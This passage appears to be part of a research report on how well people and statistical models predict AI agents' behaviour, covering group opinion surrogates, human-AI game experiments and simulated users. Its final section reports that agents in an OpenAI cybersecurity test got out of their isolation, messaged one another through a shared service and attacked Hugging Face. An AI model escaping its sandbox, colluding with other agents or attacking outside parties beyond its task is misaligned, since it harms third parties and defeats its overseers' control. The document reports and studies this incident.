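Information about neighbours improved individual prediction in all 16 settings. Knowing only the number of neighbours gave almost none of this benefit, so the benefit came from knowing their opinions. Group forecasts clearly improved on new questions, but the improvement was uncertain when the networks were also new. The clear improvement on new questions depends on which questions Itkin held out. In five other random divisions of the questions, individual prediction always improved, but group forecasts on new questions clearly improved in only two.

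Group forecasts also improved little compared with the remaining error. For Qwen on new maths problems, adding neighbours' opinions cut log loss by 37% but group error by only 6%, from 0.52 to 0.49. An error of 0.49 is equivalent to predicting the wrong side for about eight of the 32 agents.

For Llama on political statements with new networks, the extra information improved individual predictions, lowering log loss from 0.183 to 0.145, but made the group forecast worse, raising group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A surrogate that ignored all the other agents had the worst log loss of the three (0.224) but by far the lowest group error (0.17). This setting has only six test questions, and Itkin singled it out after seeing the results, so it shows that better individual predictions can accompany a worse group forecast, but not how often this happens.

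Itkin also ran new discussions with two models available through a commercial service, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.2. For Qwen 3.8 Max, adding information about neighbours again clearly improved individual predictions but did not clearly change the group forecast. For GLM 5.2, it did not clearly change either.

### Why the two kinds of accuracy can differ

Errors in predicting individuals may cancel out or add up in a forecast of the group. Suppose each of 32 agents has a 50% chance of agreeing with a statement. One surrogate puts the chance at 70% for half of the agents and 30% for the other half. It is wrong by 20 percentage points about every agent, with a log loss of 0.780, but it correctly forecasts an evenly divided group. Another surrogate says 55% for every agent. Its log loss is only 0.698, close to the best possible 0.693, but its forecast of the group average is too high by 0.1 if agreement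 counts as +1 and disagreement as −1. If agents follow the majority, that error will also affect the forecast for the next round.

A standard result in probability theory does link the two tests. It concerns the surrogate's excess log loss, meaning how much worse it does than a forecaster who knows each agent's true probabilities. If the surrogate draws each agent's choice independently, then:

error in expected group average ≤ 2√(D/2), where D = NTε + C

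N is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and ε is now the average excess log loss per decision, in nats. C measures how strongly the agents' choices within a round are correlated in ways the surrogate misses. The 2 in front of the square root is the width of the scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose the surrogate's average error is 0.001 nats per decision and C is zero. With 32 agents and eight rounds there are 256 decisions, so D is 0.256 and the formula gives 2√0.128, or about 0.72. If 60% of the real agents agree on average, the true group average is 0.2. Under the formula, the surrogate's figure could then be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.92, or 24% to 96% agreement.

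This is an upper bound on the error, which may be much smaller or even zero. Better individual predictions lower the bound, but the actual error can still rise as long as it stays below the bound. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the surrogate would need an excess log loss of about 0.00002 nats per decision. Above roughly 0.008 nats, the formula guarantees nothing, because the bound is at least as large as the full range of the scale.

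Itkin's surrogates were probably above that level. Adding past opinions lowered log loss by about 0.012 nats on new questions, so the surrogate without them must have been at least that much worse than the best possible forecast on average. Yet its measured group errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.49. Researchers therefore have to measure the group error directly. They usually can't calculate the ceiling anyway, because they don't know how much of an agent's behaviour is random.

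Correlated choices raise the ceiling further. Suppose all 32 agents agree or all disagree, depending on one coin toss. A surrogate that gives each agent an independent 50% chance of agreeing has every individual probability right, but C is 31 × 0.693, or about 21.5 nats. The expected average is also right, since it is zero for both the surrogate and the real group, but the surrogate predicts a divided group when the real one is always unanimous. A weaker version of this could occur if several agents read the same persuasive message, because the inputs to Itkin's surrogates included which side a sender took but not how good the argument was. Itkin did not measure how much such correlations mattered.

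A description of individual behaviour can also omit what determines the group's outcome. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. Groups using GPT-5.4 mini gathered together in all 12 runs when given summary statistics, and in none when given a histogram. Claude groups did the reverse when the steps were larger. Yet in separate tests, a single Claude agent tended to move towards a cluster of others under both descriptions, so this tendency alone could not explain why only one description brought the group together.

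### The test on 24 new statements

In an earlier experiment, Itkin fitted surrogates to discussions of four statements and used them, unchanged, to forecast discussions of 20 others. Adding opinions from the previous two rounds seemed to make group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen.

To check this, Itkin wrote 24 more statements, such as whether a product's warranty should remain valid after resale. Before collecting any responses, Itkin fixed the surrogates, the scoring and the main comparisons. Groups of 16 or 64 agents discussed each statement for six rounds, in 192 runs. When the surrogates started from the initial opinions, past opinions had no clear effect on the group forecasts for either model, so the new runs did not confirm the earlier contrast.

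Past opinions did reduce the squared error of the group forecast with Qwen when the surrogate could first observe three real rounds, by 11.8% over the next three rounds. But a much simpler method did far better than the surrogate, with or without past opinions.

This "two-state" model uses two probabilities: the chance that an agent who agrees now will agree in the next round, and the chance that one who disagrees now will agree. Both are estimated from the first three rounds of the same discussion, without using the network. If agents who agreed had 50 opportunities to change their minds and kept their opinion 45 times, their estimated chance of agreeing again is about 89%.

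Itkin compared it with a network surrogate from the earlier experiment, adjusted to the same three rounds by shifting its overall tendency to agree. The table shows the mean squared error of the group forecasts for rounds 4 to 6.

| Forecast after observing three rounds | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their opinion again | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Two-state model | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Network surrogate | 0.023 | 0.169 |
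| Adjusted network surrogate | 0.013 | 0.144 |

For Qwen, the adjusted network surrogate's error was more than ten times that of the two-state model, and the surrogate also did much worse than assuming that nobody would change their opinion. For Gemma, the adjusted surrogate had the lowest error, but its advantage over the two-state model was too uncertain to rely on.

These results don't show that networks are irrelevant, because a network surrogate fitted to longer discussions might do better. Itkin had fitted the surrogate to only three rounds of each earlier discussion, with the round number as a predictor, so rounds 4 to 6 were outside the range used in fitting. Holding the round number at the highest value in that range reduced the unadjusted surrogate's error for Qwen from 0.169 to 0.090, still well above the two-state model's error.

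For Qwen, observing the first three rounds made a larger difference than the choice of network surrogate. Using only the initial opinions, all six of Itkin's forecasting methods had squared errors of at least 0.23 for the same rounds, or a typical error of almost half a point on the scale from −1 to 1. With three rounds observed, the two-state model's typical error was about 0.12.

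## How well people predict what an AI system will do

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict what a system will do on a given input. A statistician may be able to predict a system's behavior well when the person who depends on it barely can. Baumann and Starnini asked a model roughly two million questions per post before forecasting how the post would spread, while someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system has usually had only a few conversations with it.

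### What a statistician has and a user lacks

If an agent keeps its promises 70% of the time, an estimate of that rate has a typical error of about 20 percentage points when based on five runs and about 1.4 points when based on 1,000.

A statistical observer can find patterns in a language model's behaviour that no user would notice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes one that predicts a model's decisions from its answers to questions about probabilities, and predicts those answers from its decisions. More capable models were generally easier to predict. They also behaved more coherently across settings, so the observer needed less information about the particular setting. But such patterns help users only if they notice them or already reason about the model in a way that fits them.

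Explanations might give users some of the knowledge they lack about a system. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, an explanation showed users which of a classifier's answers to trust. This works only if people can use an explanation to make better predictions.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers, and people inferred from each explanation how the model would answer related questions. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would infer that it would also answer that penguins can fly. These inferences matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. They were no more accurate when the explanations were more plausible (the correlation was about 0.02).

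The 80% figure doesn't show that explanations help, because nobody made predictions without them. Chen and colleagues also left out the roughly two fifths of related questions for which the explanation implied no answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made before and after reading an explanation. Their 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same design to compare kinds of explanation.

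Hong and Roth altered 50 questions in seven ways. Four were specific wording changes, and in the other three a language model wrote the new question. The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly.

| Alteration | Example | Before explanation | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding context | The pet in question is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
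| Changing a quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Changing an assumption | France has a president, not a king | 36% | 40% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With explanations, about 15 more of the 700 predictions were correct. Each type of alteration had only 100 questions, so the differences in gain between types could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve accuracy. That is too strong for the human results, because accuracy fell for one type and did not change for another. When the alteration changed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation.

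Confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If those ratings corresponded to stated probabilities of 70% and 90%, the log loss would have risen from 0.68 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The explanations would have made people's forecasts worse, even though people got more answers right.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question and that people could apply too. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict, wrongly, that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Often people just assumed that the model would repeat its first answer. This works well for small changes of wording, and it is the baseline that explanations should have to beat.

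Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The weaker model gained most when the alteration replaced a key term or changed an assumption, while the stronger one gained most reliably when it changed quantities. These models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. A model judge is a poor substitute for testing people, because on the questions that people also answered, it made the same prediction as the participants only about 60% of the time.

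### Inferring from one answer to another

Users also form expectations from what a system has already got right or wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this the human generalisation function. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

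For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey responses, predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the AI system's first answer was right.

People can generalise consistently and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that the model could solve a similar problem, but it failed on one with almost the same wording.

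Vafa and colleagues show that mistakes in predicting what a model can do can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who knows the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. The same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, so a third of its answers are wrong.

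To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored beliefs about eight of them by:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the believed chance of a correct answer, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A larger weight α increases the penalty for confidence in wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them from 0 to 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the lowest (0.466). With α at 99, which represents a user who needs 99% confidence before relying on an answer, GPT-4 had the lowest score (0.379) and Alpaca had the highest (0.392). They conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

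The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the higher weight, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and differed by only one or two percentage points. The estimate comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would think, not those of people using these models. The score also averages beliefs, without checking how often a user would reach 99% confidence and then get a wrong answer. The results show that GPT-4's advantage disappears when errors are weighted heavily, but not that it becomes a clearly worse choice.

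Later work supports the more general point that people misjudge what one success implies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that people who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might define "metaphor" correctly but fail to recognise one. This research doesn't establish whether newer models are easier or harder for users to judge.

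### What an AI delegate should do and what it will do

Expecting an AI system to do something can mean thinking that it should or predicting that it will, and research on people's expectations can mix up the two. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what people think an AI system should do. They asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate each way of splitting £10 was in a dictator game. Half were told that a person had chosen the split, and half that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf.

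People rated an equal split as the most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when they came from a language model, including every split that favoured the divider.

In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They rated it more appropriate to reject a language model's offer than the same offer from a person only when the offer was more than half the money. The paper's abstract omits this limit. They also found it just as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer as for a person.

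None of this shows what people think a language model will do. Someone may think that keeping all £10 is very inappropriate but still expect the model to do it. The participants earned a bonus for accurately forecasting the most common rating among other participants, not what the model would do. To test predictability, the researchers would have to ask people how much a particular model will give and compare the answers with what it actually gives. Einwiller and colleagues have already shown that data on such gifts is easy to collect.

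Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, came closer to testing forecasts. In 2024, they had 72 students play the beauty contest in groups of three, where the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Eleven students picked zero against the language models. Most of the eleven said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and several said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero and sharing the prize.

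In fact, both models picked 50. The students who picked zero still won, because two thirds of the average was 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won. A researcher who looked only at winnings would therefore have missed that these students' forecasts were badly wrong.

### Following advisers that are usually wrong

People's reliance on an AI system is also a doubtful sign of what they expect it to do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, some advisers were always right and others always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the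 participant.

The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Those with feedback had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

| Participants | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
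| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when people got no feedback. The first two rows come from separate experiments, but the last two come from one experiment that assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

In another experiment, people trusted the AI adviser from the start. When they disagreed with it in the first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Because this rate was already high, a good record could not raise it much, so feedback mattered mostly when it revealed mistakes.

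Participants' reliability ratings also didn't always match their reliance on advice. Unsure participants who received feedback rated the adviser that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them took its advice. They may have found its argument convincing, or had so little confidence in their own answer that they saw no risk in taking the advice. Jones and colleagues did not ask participants to predict whether the adviser's next answer would be right, so the experiments can't show whether participants took the advice for one of these reasons or because they wrongly expected it to be correct.

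An adviser that always gives the wrong answer to questions with two possible answers is perfectly predictable, and it is useful because people can choose the other answer. Someone who predicts it correctly would never follow its advice, so low reliance can be a sign of good prediction and high reliance a sign of bad prediction.

### Equal trust, different forecasts

Suppose two managers, Ana and Ben, use the same agent to negotiate with suppliers. Each rates their trust in it at 5 out of 7, and each lets it handle the same 20 negotiations. Before each one, they estimate the chance that it will reveal the company's maximum price. Ana has noticed that the agent gives in to suppliers who claim to be in a hurry, so she estimates 70% for those and 10% for the rest, while Ben estimates 10% for all of them.

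The agent reveals the price to eight of the ten suppliers who claim to be in a hurry and to one of the other ten. Ana's log loss is 0.43 and Ben's is 1.09. Someone who always forecast the agent's average from earlier negotiations, 40%, would have scored 0.69. Ana does better than this baseline and Ben does much worse, although their trust ratings and reliance are identical. Ana can now withhold the maximum price from the agent when a supplier seems rushed, but Ben doesn't know he should.

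Only the forecasts measure how well users can predict the agent. Trust ratings record an attitude, and the two managers may give the same rating for different reasons. Ana may think the agent is fast enough to justify a few leaks, while Ben may think it hardly ever leaks. Reliance also depends on the stakes and on the person's alternatives. Researchers can use either measure to study prediction only if they collect a forecast alongside it and score that forecast against what the system did.

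None of these experiments scored people's forecasts of whether an AI agent would cooperate, keep a promise or reject an offer. The predictions they scored were about answers to factual questions, and the studies of economic games measured norms or choices. Researchers could test such forecasts by showing people an agent's earlier rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking for the probability that it will cooperate in the next one. Affonso's games with Gemini 3 Pro would be a hard test because the model stopped cooperating in the last round, though people who know how humans play such games might predict this.

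## Experiments with groups of humans and AI agents

In a group of people and AI agents, a forecaster has to predict the people as well as the agents. People may choose differently when they think a partner is an AI system, and the agents may then react to those choices, so tests with only agents would miss these effects.

### Bargaining with players labelled as AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three. Each player's screen labelled the two opponents "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. The researchers rotated through all eight ways of labelling three players, so the labels were unrelated to how anyone played. Players could not see their own label.

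Each group played ten rounds, with 12 points to divide in each. Two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value steadily over two minutes, so players gained more by settling quickly. The table shows the results for groups with both labels.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
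| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the agreement | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Being left out more often accounted for 29% of the gap, and getting less when included accounted for the rest. Even when all three players joined the agreement, those labelled AI earned about 12 pence less. The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds, and it was about the same whether the researchers had described the AI players as independent agents or as delegates acting for a person.

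A forecast based on groups with only one label would have underestimated the 15 pence earnings gap in mixed groups. Players earned £0.805 in groups where everyone was labelled human and £0.768 where everyone was labelled AI, a difference of about 4 pence. The label probably matters more in mixed groups because players there can favour one label over the other.

The experiment measures how people respond to a label, and real AI agents might bargain differently from the people who stood in for them. About 9% of the players said they had doubted that the opponents labeled as AI were AI. Almost a third of those who joined a group are missing from the analysis, mostly because they or a groupmate dropped out, and the paper does not report whether the labels affected who left.

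### A public goods game in which the label made no difference

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no such penalty in a public goods game. Each group had three people and a simple computer program, labelled on screen as either human or AI. The program contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. In each of ten rounds, players had 100 tokens and saw only the group's total contribution.

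The 236 people in the analysis contributed almost the same amount under both labels, with a difference of 0.4 tokens. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. Their test treats the players as independent, although groupmates influence one another, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

Earlier contributions were a better guide than the label to how much a person would give. A person gave about 1.4 tokens more when the rest of the group had given 10 more in the previous round, and about 2.8 more when they had given 10 more themselves. The statistical model explained about 17% of the variation in contributions, or 45% after allowing for differences between individuals. The researchers did not test it on new groups.

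The program's strategy made no detectable difference either. But the analysis already accounted for the group's total previous contributions, including the program's, so it could detect only effects of the strategy beyond its effect on that total.

### Why the label mattered in only one game

In the bargaining game, a player can leave an AI partner out or offer it less. In the public goods game, every token benefits all members equally, so a player can't give the AI member less without also giving the two other people less. Players also couldn't tell whether the AI member was contributing. Mutzner and colleagues consider this lack of information central to their result.

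Choosing whom to include is only part of the explanation, since most of the bargaining gap came from worse terms within agreements. The more general factor seems to be whether people can treat one member differently from the others. The two experiments also differed in size, in their rules and in whether the labelled player was a person or a program. A cleaner test would keep the public goods game the same but show some groups each member's contribution and let other groups exclude a member.

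People can easily single out a partner when they have only one. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, but people's cooperation varied with the description.

### Choosing between human and AI partners

Telling people that a partner is an AI system can reduce cooperation. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which people showed less trust and fairness when they knew that AI was making someone's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether it was. But over repeated rounds, labels that identify AI partners can help people learn which partners are reliable.

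Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, tested this with a version of the trust game. A "selector" could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate would receive 30 points, and both candidates had already decided how many they would return. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question. In mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots using GPT-4o, and selectors met a new combination of candidates in every round.

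When the researchers hid which partners were bots, selectors did not learn to prefer the bots, although bots returned 19.1 points on average and people returned 11.4. Selectors who invested chose a human 53% of the time. They expected only 13.7 points from bots, and by the last round they expected the same from people, who were then returning 9.7. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as people's, which was a clue to who was who.

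Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that selectors attributed the bots' generosity to humans. But selectors would have made the same errors if they couldn't tell humans from bots and so expected something near the overall average from everyone.

When labels identified the bots, selectors chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% in the last five. By the end they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people, though they still underestimated the bots by about 2 points. A longer account of the research, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), covers three experiments with 975 people and reports the same reversal.

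The researchers recorded the selectors' expectations, which were forecasts of an AI agent's social behaviour, before revealing what the candidates had done. The labels made the forecasts about bots more accurate, but selectors learned only that bots were more generous than people. All the bots used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to tell a reliable AI agent from an unreliable one.

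People might be slow to notice that an AI agent has started cheating. In a repeated trust game in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), people initially trusted AI and human partners equally. Over time, they invested more with the AI partner, were more willing to continue after a loss, and adjusted less to its bad behaviour.

### When people think an AI has predicted them

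A forecast can also change the behaviour it is about. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in March 2026 with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

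In the largest of the four experiments, 42–45% of people took only the second box when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed that a random process had filled the box. No AI had actually made a prediction. In hypothetical scenarios, a human expert's prediction influenced people slightly more than an AI's, so the effect isn't unique to AI.

A forecaster who always predicts "both boxes" would be right 85% of the time among people who heard about a random process, but only 55–58% of the time among people who thought an AI had predicted their choice. For a forecaster who always predicts "only the second", accuracy would rise from 15% to 42–45%. Mentioning an AI prediction would therefore change both forecasters' accuracy even though their forecasts stayed the same.

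In another experiment, participants made the choice in five rounds and saw the result after each one. The supposed AI always predicted "both boxes" for some participants and "only the second" for the others. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The rise came from the "both boxes" group, 69% of whom took both in the last round.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that the second box was always empty for these people, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had a good reason to switch. On either explanation, accuracy rose because people changed their choices, not because of any skill at prediction. To measure skill, researchers would have to keep people from knowing about the forecast, or compare people who receive a real forecast with people who receive an arbitrary one.

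### A forecast that AI agents proved wrong

Announcing a forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups choose repeatedly between two roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey.

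Fifty agents using GPT-5.4 mini had an average journey of 64 minutes when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road. Only about 4% of the agents took it, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Groups of people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split between the two roads.

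The researchers also ran 24 groups of 20 that mixed people and agents. As the share of agents grew, traffic became more uneven, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The table shows journey times in groups of 15 agents and five people. The forecast, which is not the researchers' own, assumes that people and agents behave as they did in separate groups, with 96% of agents on the crowded road and people split evenly between the roads.

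| | Forecast from separate groups | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 85 minutes | 80 minutes |
| People | 60 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Whole group | 79 minutes | 71 minutes |

The forecast is fairly good for the agents but 16 minutes too high for the people, because it doesn't account for how people adapted to the agents. Averaging over the whole group hides most of that error. It also hides that agents' journeys took almost twice as long as people's, which would matter to anyone whose agent was driving for them.

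Results from all-human and all-AI groups can be misleading about mixed groups in other tasks too. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 agents each developed shared ways of describing abstract figures, but pairs of one person and one GPT-5 agent did not. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in a similar task and found that the results did not move steadily in one direction as the share grew. A forecaster therefore can't predict how a mixed group will behave just by picking a point between the all-human and all-AI results.

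### What a full test would require

To show that a measure predicts behaviour in mixed groups, researchers would have to fit it before the group meets, using other situations or partners. They would then forecast each person's choices, each agent's choices and the group's outcome, without telling the participants. Afterwards, they would score all three forecasts against simple baselines, such as each participant's past average. Another useful baseline is behaviour in human-only and AI-only groups, which *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on mixed groups, recommends comparing with mixed groups under matched conditions.

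Itkin's surrogates forecast individuals well but the group poorly. A simulation can also reproduce a group's average behaviour without reproducing the variation between individuals. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models in place of the people. The closest match among nine models reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling-off. But on one network, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. A score based on the group's average would not have revealed this difference.

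None of these experiments meets the requirement in full. Godazgar and colleagues used no AI agents, and Mutzner and colleagues used a fixed program. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues recorded people's forecasts of what candidates would return, but did not fit a measure in advance and use it to forecast everyone's choices. Ezaki and colleagues studied real agents alongside people and preregistered their main analysis, but it tested whether traffic became more uneven with more agents rather than predicting what each participant would do. El and colleagues forecast individual opinions in a group that mixed two AI models but included no people.

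In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer in one respect, because they measured the models before putting them in groups with people. They used a questionnaire to score how much each model tends to persuade others or go along with them. The models then played Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify and vote out a few secret "werewolves".

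In 20 of the games, one person joined seven models. The werewolves' opponents won seven of the ten games in which the person was on their side, compared with 90% of the corresponding all-AI games. The werewolves won eight of the ten in which the person was a werewolf, compared with 45% of the corresponding all-AI games. According to He and colleagues, the results are consistent in direction. But using the all-AI rates as forecasts for the mixed games gives a log loss of 0.76, worse than the 0.69 from giving each side a 50% chance. Twenty games are too few to establish whether all-AI results predict mixed ones, and the researchers did not forecast individual choices.

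### Simulated people as substitutes

Bringing people together for such tests is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to simulate them. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, published in February 2026, explains why the results are weak evidence about real people. It cites a comparison with 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. At those rates, an effect in simulated people is almost no help in predicting whether real people would show it.

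Simulated answers also tend to vary too little, and they can be right on average but wrong about the question being studied. For example, when players labelled human in the bargaining experiment faced one human and one AI opponent, they first offered about 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Simulated players who offered 2.85 to both would match the overall average but miss the effect of the label. To rule out such errors, researchers need data from people in the situation of interest, which the simulation was meant to make unnecessary.

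Simulated people seem especially unreliable in how they respond to others, which is what matters most in a group. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while most of the models either cooperated a lot in both cases or showed the reverse pattern. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents compromised on how much risk to take, as pairs of people did, but the cautious agent moved further, whereas in human pairs the bold partner did. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) used only human discussions in its comparison because discussions written by models took courses that never occurred in human groups. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue more generally that an agent can play a role convincingly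 while making decisions differently from the person it represents.

The same problem affects tests of AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability scores come partly from τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

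Simulated people can still help researchers try out a design, find confusing instructions and choose which experiments are worth running with people. Researchers can also repeat a situation with them hundreds of times, which helps in making broad comparisons between agents.

Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones, a method called statistical calibration. Suppose simulated people cooperate in 70% of 10,000 situations. The researchers also test real people in a random 200 of those situations, where the real people cooperate 50% of the time and the simulated people 68%. The simulation is 18 points too high in this sample, so the researchers subtract 18 points from 70% and estimate that real people would cooperate in 52% of all 10,000 situations. The human answers correct the simulation's bias. If the simulated answers track human behaviour closely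 enough, they can also make the estimate more precise than it would be with human answers alone.

The best case for simulation comes from *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), which checked it against human groups. People led teams of AI followers and several randomly assigned teams of people. The researchers found that the test with AI followers could measure differences in how much leaders improved their human teams, so an organisation could have some confidence in using it to compare leaders. The study does not show that AI followers behave like human ones in other respects, or that the test would predict how well an AI agent leads people.

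## What 1,200 supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026

Researchers set up every group in those experiments, but in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

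The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

### From a request for help to a joint attack

On July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. This was plausible, because ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. The agent noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software, and it used that service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

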